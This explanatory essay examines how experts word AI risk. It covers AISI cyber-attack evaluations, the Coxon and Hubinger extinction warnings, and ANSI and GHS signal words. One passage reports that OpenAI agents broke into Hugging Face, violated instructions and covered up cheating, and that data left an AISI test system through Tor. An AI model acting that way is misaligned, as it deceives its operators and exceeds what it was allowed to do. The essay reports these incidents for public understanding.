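# Why experts disagree about calling AI dangerous, and how they word its risks

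## What the word "dangerous" can mean when it is said of AI

Scientists, government agencies, campaigners and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have all issued public warnings about it. The harms they describe range from a hacked company network to human extinction, and they disagree about how to word the warnings. Some want to tell the public outright that AI is dangerous, because they think plain words are honest and get results. Others expect those words to mislead people, polarise them, or serve AI companies by making their products sound powerful. The argument reached general readers in September 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 above 10%, as The Irish Times reported in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

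This disagreement is partly about facts about AI and partly about the word "dangerous". "Danger" has a fixed meaning on a warning label but several in ordinary speech, so two people who argue over whether AI is dangerous may be arguing about different things.

### Hazard, risk and danger

Drain cleaner is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. It burns skin, and it burns the throat of anyone who swallows it. A bottle is the same hazard in a locked storeroom as on a kitchen table, but the exposure, meaning whom or what the hazard can reach, is different. In the storeroom it can reach one adult with a key and gloves, while on the table it can reach a two-year-old. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. It depends partly on the victim, since a toddler who can't read the label or get to the tap will fare worse than an adult.

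Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity, given who is exposed to the hazard and what safeguards are in place. Suppose the child has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of drinking from the bottle if it is on the table, and a one-in-a-million chance if it is locked away. The lock reduces the risk a thousandfold without changing the hazard. Analysts often calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity, which works well enough for household accidents. It works less well at the extremes, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product as one certain death, and few people would treat the two alike.

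In everyday speech, people use "danger" for all of these. "Drain cleaner is dangerous" describes a hazard. "It's dangerous to leave that on the table" describes a high risk. "The child is in danger", said once the cap is off, describes an immediate threat. Listeners rarely misunderstand because they can see the bottle and the child, but when someone calls AI dangerous, they usually can't see the situation being described.

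### What "AI is dangerous" leaves open

"AI is dangerous" can refer to the chatbots and coding tools on sale today, models that a company has built but not released, or systems that nobody has built. The statement also leaves open who is in danger, how the harm would happen, and how likely it is. At least five versions of the claim were in circulation in 2026, and they need quite different evidence.

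- "People already use AI to do harm." This concerns existing products, and it needs investigated incidents, with some idea of what the attackers would have managed without AI. The Jakarta Post, in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), listed the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department as recent targets of separate AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the attributions hold, misuse is happening. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a tidier phishing email to a break-in that software carried out alone, so the list does not settle how much the AI added.
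- "This model has an ability that could enable serious harm." Specialists call such an ability a dangerous capability. The claim needs a controlled test of a named model, with the conditions written down. It is a claim about a hazard, and it can be true of a model that no criminal ever touches.
- "AI systems can do harm that nobody asked for." This needs records of what the system did and of what its operators had told it and allowed it to do. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI catastrophe, accepts that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. The claim does not depend on volition. It does depend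 on test conditions. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident in which data left one of its testing systems through the Tor anonymity network, it also stated that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. The public does not get models in that state.
- "AI will make serious cyberattacks more common within a few years." This is a forecast of risk, so it needs evidence about attackers' intentions and the state of defences as well as about models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made such a forecast in November 2026, calling a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical national infrastructure "highly likely" by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, put the cause largely on the side of exposure. In the speech that The Straits Times previewed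 in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he denied that AI had invented new ways to attack and blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.
- "Future AI could kill most or all of humanity." Extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is what researchers call an existential risk. There are no past cases to count, so the claim has to rest on an argument that sets out each step and each assumption for others to attack. Percentages alone do not do this work. The Irish Times cited one estimate of 30.5% and another of 0.38%, but the larger figure was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the smaller one for extinction by the end of this century. Some of that gap is disagreement and some of it is two different questions.

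A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The Breakthrough Journal essay gives little credence to talk of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, but still treats AI as a powerful tool for criminals and hostile governments. Refuting the argument about extinction would not weaken the claim about criminals.

### One measured finding

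Of the five claims, the one about a dangerous capability is the easiest to test. In April 2026, AISI published a well-known test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the model performed in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

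The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising near that limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher one. However, the network lacked active defenders and the defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the test provided little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

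AISI therefore concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it a way in. The institute could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The sample was also small, with three successes in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on that one network runs from about 7% to 65%.

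AISI had measured the model's capability, which corresponds to the strength of the liquid in the kitchen example. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many real networks resemble the simulated one, who can obtain the model, what safeguards its developer runs, and how much damage a break-in would do. AISI did not use the word "dangerous" in its post. Journalists introduced it. Quinn's article, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, opened with the institute's inability to tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. That describes the limit fairly, but the test could not answer the question in the headline.

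Later models soon beat the score. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

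This result removes some, but not all, of April's doubt about better-defended networks. AISI had again switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to work their way towards.

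Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, moved cautiously from describing a hazard towards describing a risk. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* as writing that the results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This second statement takes into account how exposed real networks are, which tests on simulated networks cannot measure.

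### Alarmism and complacency

People in this debate freely call each other "alarmist" and "complacent". The words can be useful if alarmism means stating a risk more strongly than the evidence supports, and complacency means stating it more weakly or leaving it out. Both then describe how a claim compares with the evidence, whatever its tone. The journalist Jesse Singal treats alarmism as a tone when he writes that AI might kill every one of us and adds that "there's no non-alarmist way to say this" (Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*). His sentence is frightening, but whether it is alarmist depends on how high a probability "might" implies and whether the evidence supports it.

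The claim "AI can now break into any company" overstates AISI's April result, so it is alarmist even in dry bureaucratic prose. "It only beat a toy" is complacent, because AISI concluded that the model could break into small, weakly defended real systems.

Smaller errors are more common and harder to spot. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours in the December test. That was its fastest run; the median was about 15 hours, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains below its headline. Mathur called the December network "small, weakly defended", which was AISI's description of the April one. Both errors were worded calmly, but the first makes the model look faster than it usually was, and the second makes its target look easier to attack.

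Whether a forecast is complacent or alarmist has to be judged by the evidence available when it was made. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its December network, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the institute's first try. The forecast was wrong, but it was complacent only if AISI had reason to know better at the time. Repeating it after that result would be complacent. This standard is harder to apply to extinction, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, and a charge of alarmism often just restates that disagreement.

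### Why people respond differently to a danger and to a risk

People can agree on the evidence and still want different things done about it. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies select which dangers to attend to largely on moral and political grounds, namely whom to blame and who answers to whom. These dangers can be real, and the theory is about why people fear one danger while a comparable one goes unnoticed. Similarly, in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, the risk scholar Andrew Maynard compares safety and compliance frameworks to see how AI companies choose which risks to put first. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, accordingly want to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics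 of risk.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave "risk" and "danger" his own meanings. He called a possible loss a risk when people trace it to a decision, and a danger when it comes at them from outside. The same event can be both. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the attack is a risk for the company that chose to release the model and a danger for the hospital, which had no part in that choice. This may be why a probability that reassures the company does so little to reassure the hospital, which never agreed to accept any chance of an attack. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, made much the same point about AI to The Irish Times without using Luhmann's terms. She said that the people who carry most of the risk are not the people who decide, and she compared the executives to bankers before the crash of 2008.

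The French sociologist Robert Castel described a historical shift in psychiatry from the idea of dangerousness to the idea of risk. Doctors had once judged dangerousness to be a quality of the individual patient, which they could confirm only after the patient had done something terrible. Administrators later worked with risk factors, abstract traits that they could detect, measure and manage across a whole population, often without meeting anyone. This let them act early and at scale, but the moral question of who was to blame was no longer considered.

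Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, applies Douglas and Castel to AI and writes that "danger is invoked and risk is administered". Some organisations do both. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophic damage, and six days later the company announced that outside evaluators would work inside it to test safeguards. AISI writes of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and then tracks benchmarks for the abilities that might precede it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls the industry's handling of existential threats "entirely inadequate" and gives the companies letter grades on 37 indicators. Parra-Orlandoni argues that each vocabulary justifies its own kind of remedy. Talk of danger justifies moral limits and emergency powers, while talk of risk leads to audits and reports. In her account,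 people who hear AI described as a danger will not accept a threshold as an answer.

The essay offers an interpretation that fits some claims about AI better than others. She argues that AI doom does not easily become a risk because it is diffuse, irreversible and hard to pin on any single actor. That is plausible for extinction, but much less so for attacks on company networks, which AISI can count. The language of risk also does not always lead to routine measures. In December, Haigh wrote of a changed "risk calculus" and told organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat any exposed system they could not monitor as possibly compromised already.

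Parra-Orlandoni's cases of mismatch are more convincing. Facebook had long answered critics with dashboards and transparency reports. These were useless in 2021, after its own research on harm to teenagers came out and the accusation became "you knew and you didn't stop it". During the pandemic, American governors quickly obtained emergency authority, then spent months working out which businesses were essential. The economist Raghuram Rajan had the opposite problem from Facebook. In 2005 he told central bankers that financial innovation had raised the small chance of a "catastrophic meltdown", and he proposed precautions. His argument was about probabilities, but on her reading his audience heard only "catastrophic meltdown" and all but dismissed him.

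## The dispute over saying plainly that AI is dangerous

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes much of the thread, in which Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. The thread had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

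Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the chance was above 10% "within the next decade". That period runs to about 2036, so the "10% chance" by 2030 in The Irish Times's headline seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Hubinger also wrote that present models pose a low risk, and that he was worried about a future superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. That article's headline omitted the distinction, as did NDTV's.

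Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work in developing AI, made the number more credible. On 9 September he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that remark alongside his own range of 10% to 20%. His BBC comment therefore supports Hubinger's number only as a reasonable guess.

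Many people outside the AI companies treated Hubinger's reply as either a communications gaffe or fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market flotation, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport interpreted it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

At an event in New York on 21 September, an AFP reporter asked members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that advises the United Nations, about Coxon's statements. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported their answers. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa said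 people had long talked about AI risk as if either "the killer robots are coming" or "it doesn't really matter", when the truth was more nuanced. "You can't turn that into ideology," she said. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel and a pioneer of modern AI, pointed to a practical problem with shouting very loudly: "someone else can also shout very loudly". He asked for "a global rational discussion" of the uncertainty and of how severe the risks are.

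The UN's own human rights chief, Volker Türk, had used stronger language earlier in the month, calling for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late", as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The case for plain warnings

More than a year before Coxon, Nate Soares argued for speaking the same way. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people to say what they actually believe about AI's dangers, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. The essay also asks readers to pre-order the book.

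He judges courage by the content of a warning, not its tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator that it's fine to disagree, and then say what they think the real problem is. Someone who is deeply worried about superintelligence but warns the senator only about terrorists and bioweapons fails his test, however forcefully they speak.

Soares also argues that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a claim, so someone who sounds embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone teaches the audience to find the belief embarrassing. He describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official, who already shared the fear the guests were hiding, answered that they were much more worried that AI could begin improving itself and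 wipe humanity out, and that this might start within three years. The story is thin evidence, because Soares can't share all the details of such dinners, and people have told him that politicians simply say what they think their supporters want to hear.

Soares also thinks audiences notice when a speaker's request doesn't match the warning, a mismatch he calls "fishy". Anyone who believed everybody was about to die would ask for more than an annual report, so a speaker who asks only for the report seems either to disbelieve the warning or to want something else.

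His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his loose summary, required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He knew some of the people who helped draft it, and he advised stating much more explicitly in the bill that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this would take strongly enforced regulation. The bill contained little about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

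One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would set the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said it would entrench the existing technology companies. He concluded that politicians still saw AI as a normal young industry whose leaders wanted rules to keep out competitors, and that nobody had got the danger across to them.

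Soares concedes that the episode does not favour either reading. The veto fits both his friend's view that the bill asked for too much and his own view that it explained too little, and California never tried a blunter or blander bill for comparison. What Cruz and Vance said doesn't help much either, because neither had a vote in Sacramento, and a politician who understood the extinction argument and rejected it might have said the same things.

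The two friends may have wanted different results. In the comments under his essay, Soares recalled saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admitted that hindsight may have skewed his memory in his favor. A critic there asked who would have switched to supporting a tougher bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weaker one surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had no strong view on whether it would have passed.

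Soares puts more trust in the advance praise for his book, and he is fairly open about how he collected it. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Emails to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so in public. Soares remembers almost everyone they reached through a friend of a friend, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, responding well, but he and his colleagues tried to keep a table of their attempts and failed to maintain it.

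The praise shows that a blunt book can impress prominent people whom its authors had never met, but not that bluntness was the reason, because nobody sent a milder book to a comparable group. A senator also risks much more by voting than an endorser does by writing a blurb, and the refusals from Congress suggest that senators know this. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 does not mean the same approach would have worked in 2023. A commenter thought that almost all of the change came from better AI rather than braver speech. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, before the most recent advances.

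Soares had also advised speakers to act as if the threat were obvious. A commenter named Buck objected that listeners notice when a speaker misjudges what they already believe. If a speaker presents a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they feel awkward asking why anyone would believe it. Buck prefers to state concerns plainly while signalling which ones need more argument. For example, people accept that AI is "a huge deal" more readily than that it "might want to take our stuff".

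Soares agreed that nobody should fake certainty or ignore what the audience thinks. He explained that the part he considered obvious was narrower than the prediction of doom. In his view, companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, which is reckless whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%. A commenter arguing from the 25% estimate objected that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so an honest speaker with that estimate couldn't simply say that AI should be stopped. Such a speaker would need a longer and less striking statement to say what they believe.

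### Shouting and ideology

Bengio's remark about shouting is a prediction that loud warnings will produce loud denials, and both were common in September. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that only two opinions were being heard, one that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and the other that such warnings are just marketing. The denials came from both political sides. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, described people "apparently on the right" who spread falsehoods about Coxon's career and portrayed him as a Democratic operative. On the same story, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described mostly left-leaning critics who reflexively dismissed the warning as an attempt to scare them. Science and Culture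 Today, an advocacy site, told its readers that old age could kill them too.

This looks like what Bengio predicted, but the denials might have come anyway. People who favour blunt warnings can also point out that experts had been giving quieter ones for years. According to Axios, Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's number was hardly new, yet within days of Coxon's thread, Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". A warning that provokes denials may still be better than one that nobody hears. But it's hard to credit the response entirely to the thread's wording, because it followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

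Ressa's objection is different, because a debate can become ideological whether its language is mild or strong. Once people treat a belief about AI as a sign of which side they are on, new evidence no longer changes their minds. The headline about "apocalyptic" rhetoric covered only half of her complaint. She was equally critical of people who talk as if the risk didn't matter, which is complacent if the evidence suggests it does.

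Defenders of plain speech can reply that a blunt statement doesn't have to be crude. Hubinger's included a probability, a time limit and a sentence about the low risk from present models. But he couldn't control which sentence people repeated, and they repeated the one about killing all humans much more than the one about present models. Anyone who wants to speak plainly and with nuance has to put the nuance in the sentence that people will quote.

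### How far to trust insiders

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI are not gurus and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He thinks that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In Prospect he was dismayed that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks part of the reason is that stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator* have prepared audiences to believe in rebellious machines. He also says the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and a warning that such an invention might kill everyone flatters its inventor.

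Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, lamented in the same article "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says interviewers are amazed by insiders, whether they promise wonders or disaster, while critics end up in what she calls the "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise in the discussion. Her argument is strong because the ways AI might kill people involve biology, warfare and infrastructure, and the author at Talking Points Memo suspects, as Marcus does, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about those fields.

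The best reply separates Coxon's claim that people at the companies believe AI could kill everyone from his claim that the danger is real. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, and Marcus values the thread for that reason, though he thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon. Marcus also calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, given his more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Colleagues supported the testimony too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But Coxon has no special knowledge of whether his colleagues are right, and Ball and Bender are correct that a job title proves little about that.

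But it proves little in either direction. Ball points to early AI researchers who expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. Forecasters have also erred the other way, as AISI did when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its December network. The concern also extends beyond two companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Bender could fairly answer that the survey still covered only people in the field.

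Interests on both sides should be weighed in the same way, though they don't settle whether what Coxon and Barral said is true. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon said he had left two months before any of his equity vested. He therefore had less to gain than most people from making Anthropic's products sound powerful. Barral, who warned against investing in fear, works for a company that sells AI and has reasons to want the public to stay calm.

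### Attention to present harms

Marcus wrote in September that AI already does harm and that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". Ball's list of present harms includes stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that lawmakers who write rules for an imagined future will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint after a keynote speech, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. When someone in the audience said that the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already well known, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

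The journal *Nature* had said much the same in a 2023 editorial. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments race to own one, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

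In *Nature and the machines* (2023), a direct reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly argue that an influential journal should consider the consequences of being wrong, and that *Nature* had failed to do so. Mistaken fears of extinction would waste some of the world's attention, but the loss could be total if *Nature* is mistaken. The weakness of this reply is that it works for any sufficiently terrible possibility, including silly ones. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that most people are regularly told to worry about some tiny chance of a massive disaster, and have learned to ignore it. Soares agreed that advocates do damage when they argue this way, and would rather they said the danger is large, if they think it is.

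A simpler reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that he half agrees with critics who say the big AI companies are creating a scare to distract from present problems. He also shares Hinton's concern about the security threats from advanced models, and he does not consider the two views mutually exclusive. Whether concern about one harm leaves people less worried about another, or legislators with less time for it, is an empirical question.

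Marcus also argues, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. He says that by announcing that AGI was near, they gave the companies free publicity and made governments want it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person.) His example is Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who turned to OpenAI after Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Marcus says that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. He is right to hedge, because defence officials could also have learned what the models do from using them or from the companies' salespeople.

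### Disagreeing about AI and disagreeing about words

Some of these people would still disagree about wording even if they agreed on every fact about AI. Soares and his friend both feared advanced AI and wanted a law, but they disagreed about how much to say in it. Bengio wants the public to discuss how severe the risks are. Judging by his remarks in New York, he disagrees with Coxon about how loudly to warn people and about keeping evidence separate from extrapolation. A more frightening test result might not change his mind about shouting.

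Marcus is in nearly the opposite position. He disputes Coxon's timeline but doesn't object to strong language, and he himself calls the thinking at the two companies "transparently self-indulgent and dangerous". Soares's advice about courage therefore doesn't apply to him. Only evidence about what AI will be able to do, and when, could resolve his disagreement with Coxon.

In other cases, the choice of words is harder to separate from a claim of fact. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher at the University of Washington, told UW News that she found the summer's hacks somewhat alarming because companies were running complicated, interconnected systems without many standard safeguards or much auditing. But she objected that the results were unsurprising to security experts and that people had sensationalised them as "AI risk". Saying that an AI escaped places the cause in the machine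 rather than in the company that ran it without proper safeguards, and the two causes call for different fixes. Her colleague Noah Smith said that the public had heard about the beast getting out of the cage without learning enough about the cage. He thought the hacks might establish a new capability without establishing the broader risk that people infer from them.

The dispute also involves a moral question. Critics tell Soares that he loves truth so much that he refuses to admit a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He answers that the trade-off is mostly imaginary, since honest warnings also work better. If he is wrong, people who fear extinction will have to choose between saying so and getting a modest law passed, and experiments can't settle which they should choose.

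### Claims that experiments could test

Several of the arguments rest on predictions about how audiences behave, and researchers could test those predictions without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

- Listeners copy the speaker's embarrassment. The same actor could give the same warning confidently to some audiences and apologetically to others, and researchers could then compare how serious each audience thinks the threat is.
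- People respond better to a speaker's real worry than to a tamer substitute. This needs a random split between, say, a warning about superintelligence and one about bioweapons. Soares's claim is mainly about politicians, so a result from online volunteers would answer only part of it.
- A mild request makes a grave warning less believable. Researchers would have to vary the warning and the request separately. Soares's account predicts an unusual drop in belief when a warning of extinction comes with a request for annual reports.
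- Treating a contested claim as obvious puts people off. If Buck is right, listeners will raise fewer objections aloud but hold more of them in private.
- Loud warnings produce loud denials. Researchers could show people an apocalyptic or a measured version of the same evidence, offer everyone the same rebuttal, and count who passes it on. Bengio's remark implies more takers after the apocalyptic version.
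- Audiences trust AI insiders too much. Attributing one forecast to a company researcher, an academic and a critic would measure the trust. Whether it is too much depends on how often each group's past forecasts came true.
- Talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. Researchers can compare people who read about extinction with people who don't, and some have already run that experiment.

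## Fixed meanings of "danger" in labels, treaties and AI safety frameworks

People who argue over whether AI is dangerous usually choose their own meaning for the word, but people who write safety labels must follow published standards for when to print DANGER. Scientists who classify causes of cancer and diplomats who negotiate climate treaties have also had to settle what such words commit them to. AI companies and legislators have been trying to do the same since 2023.

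### Warning labels

The main American standard for safety labels on products is Z535.4, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It has three signal words for hazards that can injure people. Kollmorgen's *Safety Words*, a manufacturer's guide, gives the definitions side by side:

- DANGER marks a hazardous situation that *will* cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it.
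- WARNING marks one that *could* cause death or serious injury.
- CAUTION marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury.

DANGER and WARNING differ in how certain the harm is, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in how severe it is. All three describe what happens to someone who fails to avoid the hazard, without indicating how likely that failure is. A DANGER label on a high-voltage cabinet is correct even if the cabinet has a good lock and has never hurt anyone.

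The international standard, ISO 3864-2, uses the words the same way, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*. Both standards limit DANGER to the most extreme situations. *ANSI safety sign standards*, a guide from the sign seller MySafetySign, explains that ANSI kept narrowing the definition because overuse had raised "cry wolf" concerns. The traditional definition from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, is much broader, so two DANGER signs in the same factory may follow different rules.

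The United Nations created a separate system for chemicals, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), to standardise how countries classify and label them (UNITAR, *GHS Companion Guide*, 2024). EPA's *Glossary of Label Elements Included in GHS* lists its only two signal words, "Danger" for the more severe hazard categories and "Warning" for the less severe ones. The categories have numerical limits. For example, a chemical that is poisonous to swallow gets "Danger" if the dose that kills half the test animals is 300 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight. Weaker poisons get "Warning" up to a higher limit, above which no signal word is needed.

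These categories compare severity only within one class of hazard, according to East Carolina University's *Globally Harmonized System (GHS)*. A flammable liquid and a poison that are both labeled "Danger" aren't necessarily equally hazardous. American pesticide labels use all three of ANSI's words, but they use them to rank a product's short-term toxicity, according to the National Pesticide Information Center's *Signal Words Fact Sheet*.

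The standards make it possible to show that someone has misused the word "danger", even though they haven't given it one meaning everywhere. If a manufacturer prints DANGER on a machine that can only bruise a finger, a critic can point to the definition instead of arguing about whether the label sounds too alarming.

### Whether readers can tell the words apart

Most people who see a label have never read the standard behind it, so they rely on the ordinary meaning of its words. Jensen and McCammack (2004), in *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, asked 59 college students to rate the severity that five words suggested. The students rated "Deadly" the most severe, followed by "Danger", then "Warning" and "Caution" in a tie, and "Notice" last. The tie is a problem for ANSI, which uses "Warning" when death is possible and "Caution" when the risk is a minor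 injury.

Another experiment, *Hazards associated with three signal words and four colours on warning signs*, did find the intended order overall. People agreed most about DANGER, especially on a red background. They disagreed slightly, but significantly, about how much hazard WARNING and CAUTION conveyed.

*Influence of warning label words on perceived hazard level* (Jarrard, Simpson and Wogalter, 1994) used a more realistic set-up. Participants saw 16 household product labels, nine with the experimental warnings and seven fillers without warnings. A signal word made a product seem more hazardous than the same warning message without one. Perceived hazard differed significantly between NOTE and DANGER, but not between CAUTION and WARNING. People may still perceive CAUTION and WARNING differently, but by too little for the study to detect.

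In *Printed Warning Statements and Signal Words on Intended Carefulness*, participants said they would be more careful after reading a statement headed DEADLY than after the same statement headed DANGER. These are stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than behavior. ANSI's signal words don't include DEADLY, so its highest level, DANGER, sounds less severe than it could.

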